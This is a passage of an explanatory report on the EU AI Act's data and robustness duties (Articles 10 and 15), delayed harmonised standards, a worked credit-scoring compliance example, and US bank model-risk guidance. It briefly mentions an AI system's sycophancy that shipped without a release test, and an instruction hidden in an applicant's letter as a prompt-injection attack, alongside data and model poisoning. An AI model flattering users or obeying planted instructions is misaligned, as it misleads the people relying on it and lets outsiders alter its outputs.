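*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products. The listed uses include recruitment, education and credit assessment, and the products include medical devices, toys and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The later date would normally apply to a sepsis model sold in the EU as a medical device.

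General assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot are not high-risk in themselves, but a company that turns one into a credit-scoring system becomes the provider of that system. The original developer must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting either article. The lender would also have a reason to delay a redesign, even if drift made one necessary. The amending law's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining a model on newer loans would end it.

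### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers training data, validation data (used to tune a model and choose between versions) and test data. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a provider must have data management practices that cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. The provider must also look for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. It would have to state and justify assumptions about what the data measure, such as Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis.

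The data must be relevant and representative enough, and they must be complete and without errors "to the best extent possible". In its non-binding summary on the same page, the Commission omits "to the best extent possible" and says that data sets must be free of errors. Hardly any large data set could meet that standard. Even the sensor data that people had already inspected contained many labelling errors.

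Data must also suit the place and people the system will serve. The lender would breach this rule if it used its archive of old loans from one city to score applicants across the country.

Looking for bias can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity. The amended Act allows providers to use it for this purpose only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

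Article 10 applies to the data used to build and test a system, not to the live data it receives. If a credit bureau's import program drops a decimal point in the live data, the resulting fault comes under Article 15.

### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level, and the measure it used, in the instructions for use. This gives customers a figure to compare with their own results after an update.

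The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults inside it or in its surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine that changes the format of the images a model receives. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve resilience, so the lender could cite its last-known-good copy of the data or its loan officers with a rulebook.

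Article 15 has a separate rule for feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* describes a hiring system that is biased against one group and becomes more so when retrained on its own outputs. Providers must reduce this risk as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after launch. A lender that retrains its model once a year could argue that the rule doesn't apply. It would still have to examine the new training data for bias under Article 10, which specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

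On security, a system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter is plainly an outsider's attempt to alter the output.

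Outside suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs to comply. This rule exempts most free, open-source tools and components, though not general-purpose AI models. A provider that builds on a package like LiteLLM would therefore have to check it without such an agreement.

Neither article sets a numerical threshold. If one lender's model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter 70% of the time and another's 80% of the time, Article 15 doesn't establish whether either is accurate enough. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for deciding what is appropriate, with stricter controls for greater risks. Until regulators or courts decide what is appropriate, each provider has to judge for itself and defend its judgement.

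### The unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into things a provider can test. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding requirements unless evidence shows otherwise.

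The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption covers Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It doesn't cover Articles 10 or 15, so a lender could follow EN 18286 fully and still not know how many errors its training data is allowed to contain.

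In July 2026, the standards on data sets, bias and AI cybersecurity were still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The cybersecurity draft went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Existing international standards on data quality and neural network robustness can help a provider choose its tests, but following them doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

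To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed standards could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the consultation would then be left for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned the faster process could undermine consensus.

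The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the first deadline. The duties will apply on the fixed dates even if the standards are late.

### The duties applied to a credit-scoring service

If the lender builds a new model from 200,000 past loans and launches it in January 2028, both articles apply, and the lender must keep a technical file that demonstrates compliance.

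For most listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Only biometric systems on that list may need assessment by an outside certification body. Authorities can inspect the lender's file, but the first independent check may not happen until after launch. The table shows the evidence the lender might keep and how an authority or a hired auditor could test it.

| Subject | Evidence the lender keeps | What an assessor could do |
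|---|---|---|
| Errors in the data | Sources, labelling rules and results of automated checks | Compare a random sample with the original loan papers |
| Representativeness | Make-up of the training data and of current applicants | Recount both and test accuracy in each group |
| Accuracy | The declared figure and how the lender calculated it | Recalculate it on loans the model hasn't seen |
| Stability | Saved scores for 5,000 reference applications, rerun after every update | Send the same applications to the live service |
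| Feedback loops | Repayment by a random sample of people the model would have refused | Compare actual with predicted defaults |
| Attacks | File hashes, package lists, access logs and attack tests | Plant false records in a copy of the data and count how many the checks catch |

If the assessor compares 300 loan records with the original papers and finds nine errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, or about 6,000 of the 200,000 loans. The true rate could reasonably be between 1.5% and 5.5%. The law sets no maximum error rate. If an inexpensive check would have caught most of the errors, the lender would struggle to argue that its data are correct "to the best extent possible". Its case would be stronger if the errors came from old branches whose records no longer exist.

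Stability is easier to check, because an ordinary scoring model should give the same application the same score each time. If 40 of the 5,000 reference scores have changed and the lender has no record of an update, the assessor has found a fault or an undocumented change. By contrast, a claim that 4% of approved applicants default within a year can't be tested on the new model's own loans until January 2029 at the earliest. Until then, the assessor has to use older loans that the lender kept out of training.

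To learn whether the applicants it refuses would repay, the lender has to lend to some of them. If its model rejects 30,000 applicants a year and the lender approves a random 1% of them anyway, it will learn how 300 of them repay. If the model predicted 90 defaults in this group and only 45 occur, it is rejecting many people who would have repaid, and retraining on approved loans alone would probably not have revealed this. The lender loses money on the 45 loans that default, so it might limit the test to small amounts.

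### Model supervision at US banks

US bank supervisors have been checking models for much longer. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced both documents on 17 April 2026 (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

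The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation, which banks generally carry out before they first use a model. Validation has three parts: examining the design and assumptions, comparing predictions with what happened, and monitoring the model as customers and markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

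Articles 10 and 15 don't require the people who check a model to be independent of those who built it. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why independence matters, because it did much worse in the Michigan team's test than in Epic's own. Under a duty to declare accuracy, Epic would have put its own figure in the instructions, but it took an independent test to show how the model performed at the Michigan team's hospital.

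Under the US guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. The lender's misplaced decimal point could corrupt its credit scores, fraud alerts and loss forecasts at once. If the three models were reviewed separately, each reviewer might treat the error as a small problem.

Unlike the EU's duties, the US guidance isn't binding. The 2026 version states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". However, supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about these newer models.

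The agencies say they drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience, but the revised guidance gives no evidence that supervision made model failures rarer. It contains no count of failures before or after 2011 and no comparison between supervised and unsupervised banks. Those years show that banks can make validation routine, but not how much harm it prevents. Researchers could compare failures at banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets, if both groups recorded failures the same way. Similar evidence can't exist yet for Articles 10 and 15, because neither applies until December 2027.

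### Arguments for and against binding duties

The best argument for binding duties is that operators often neglect checks they already know about. Cloudflare staged its software releases but not its configuration changes, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy although its staff had discussed the risk, and most of the download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined didn't check images against the hashes supplied with them. A legal duty helps staff who want to run a check argue against a manager who wants to skip it. It also prevents competitors from saving money by skipping it. But a duty as general as Article 15 wouldn't have specifically required OpenAI to test for sycophancy.

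The main objection is cost. The 2026 amendment describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected, though it gives no figure. It attributes the problem to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, so some of the cost comes from uncertainty and may fall once the standards are ready. The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical files.

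A more serious objection is that a provider can have good paperwork and a system that may still perform badly. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A lender whose model failed half of those tests could truthfully answer yes. The order in which the standards are arriving makes this worse, because providers can already show that they have an approved management system but have no agreed way to show that their data are good enough.

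Authorities could reduce the problem by asking for evidence that others can test. An assessor can rerun the lender's 5,000 reference applications in an afternoon and check whether the scores match. A written policy on keeping scores stable would be quicker to read, but the assessor couldn't tell from it that 40 scores had changed.
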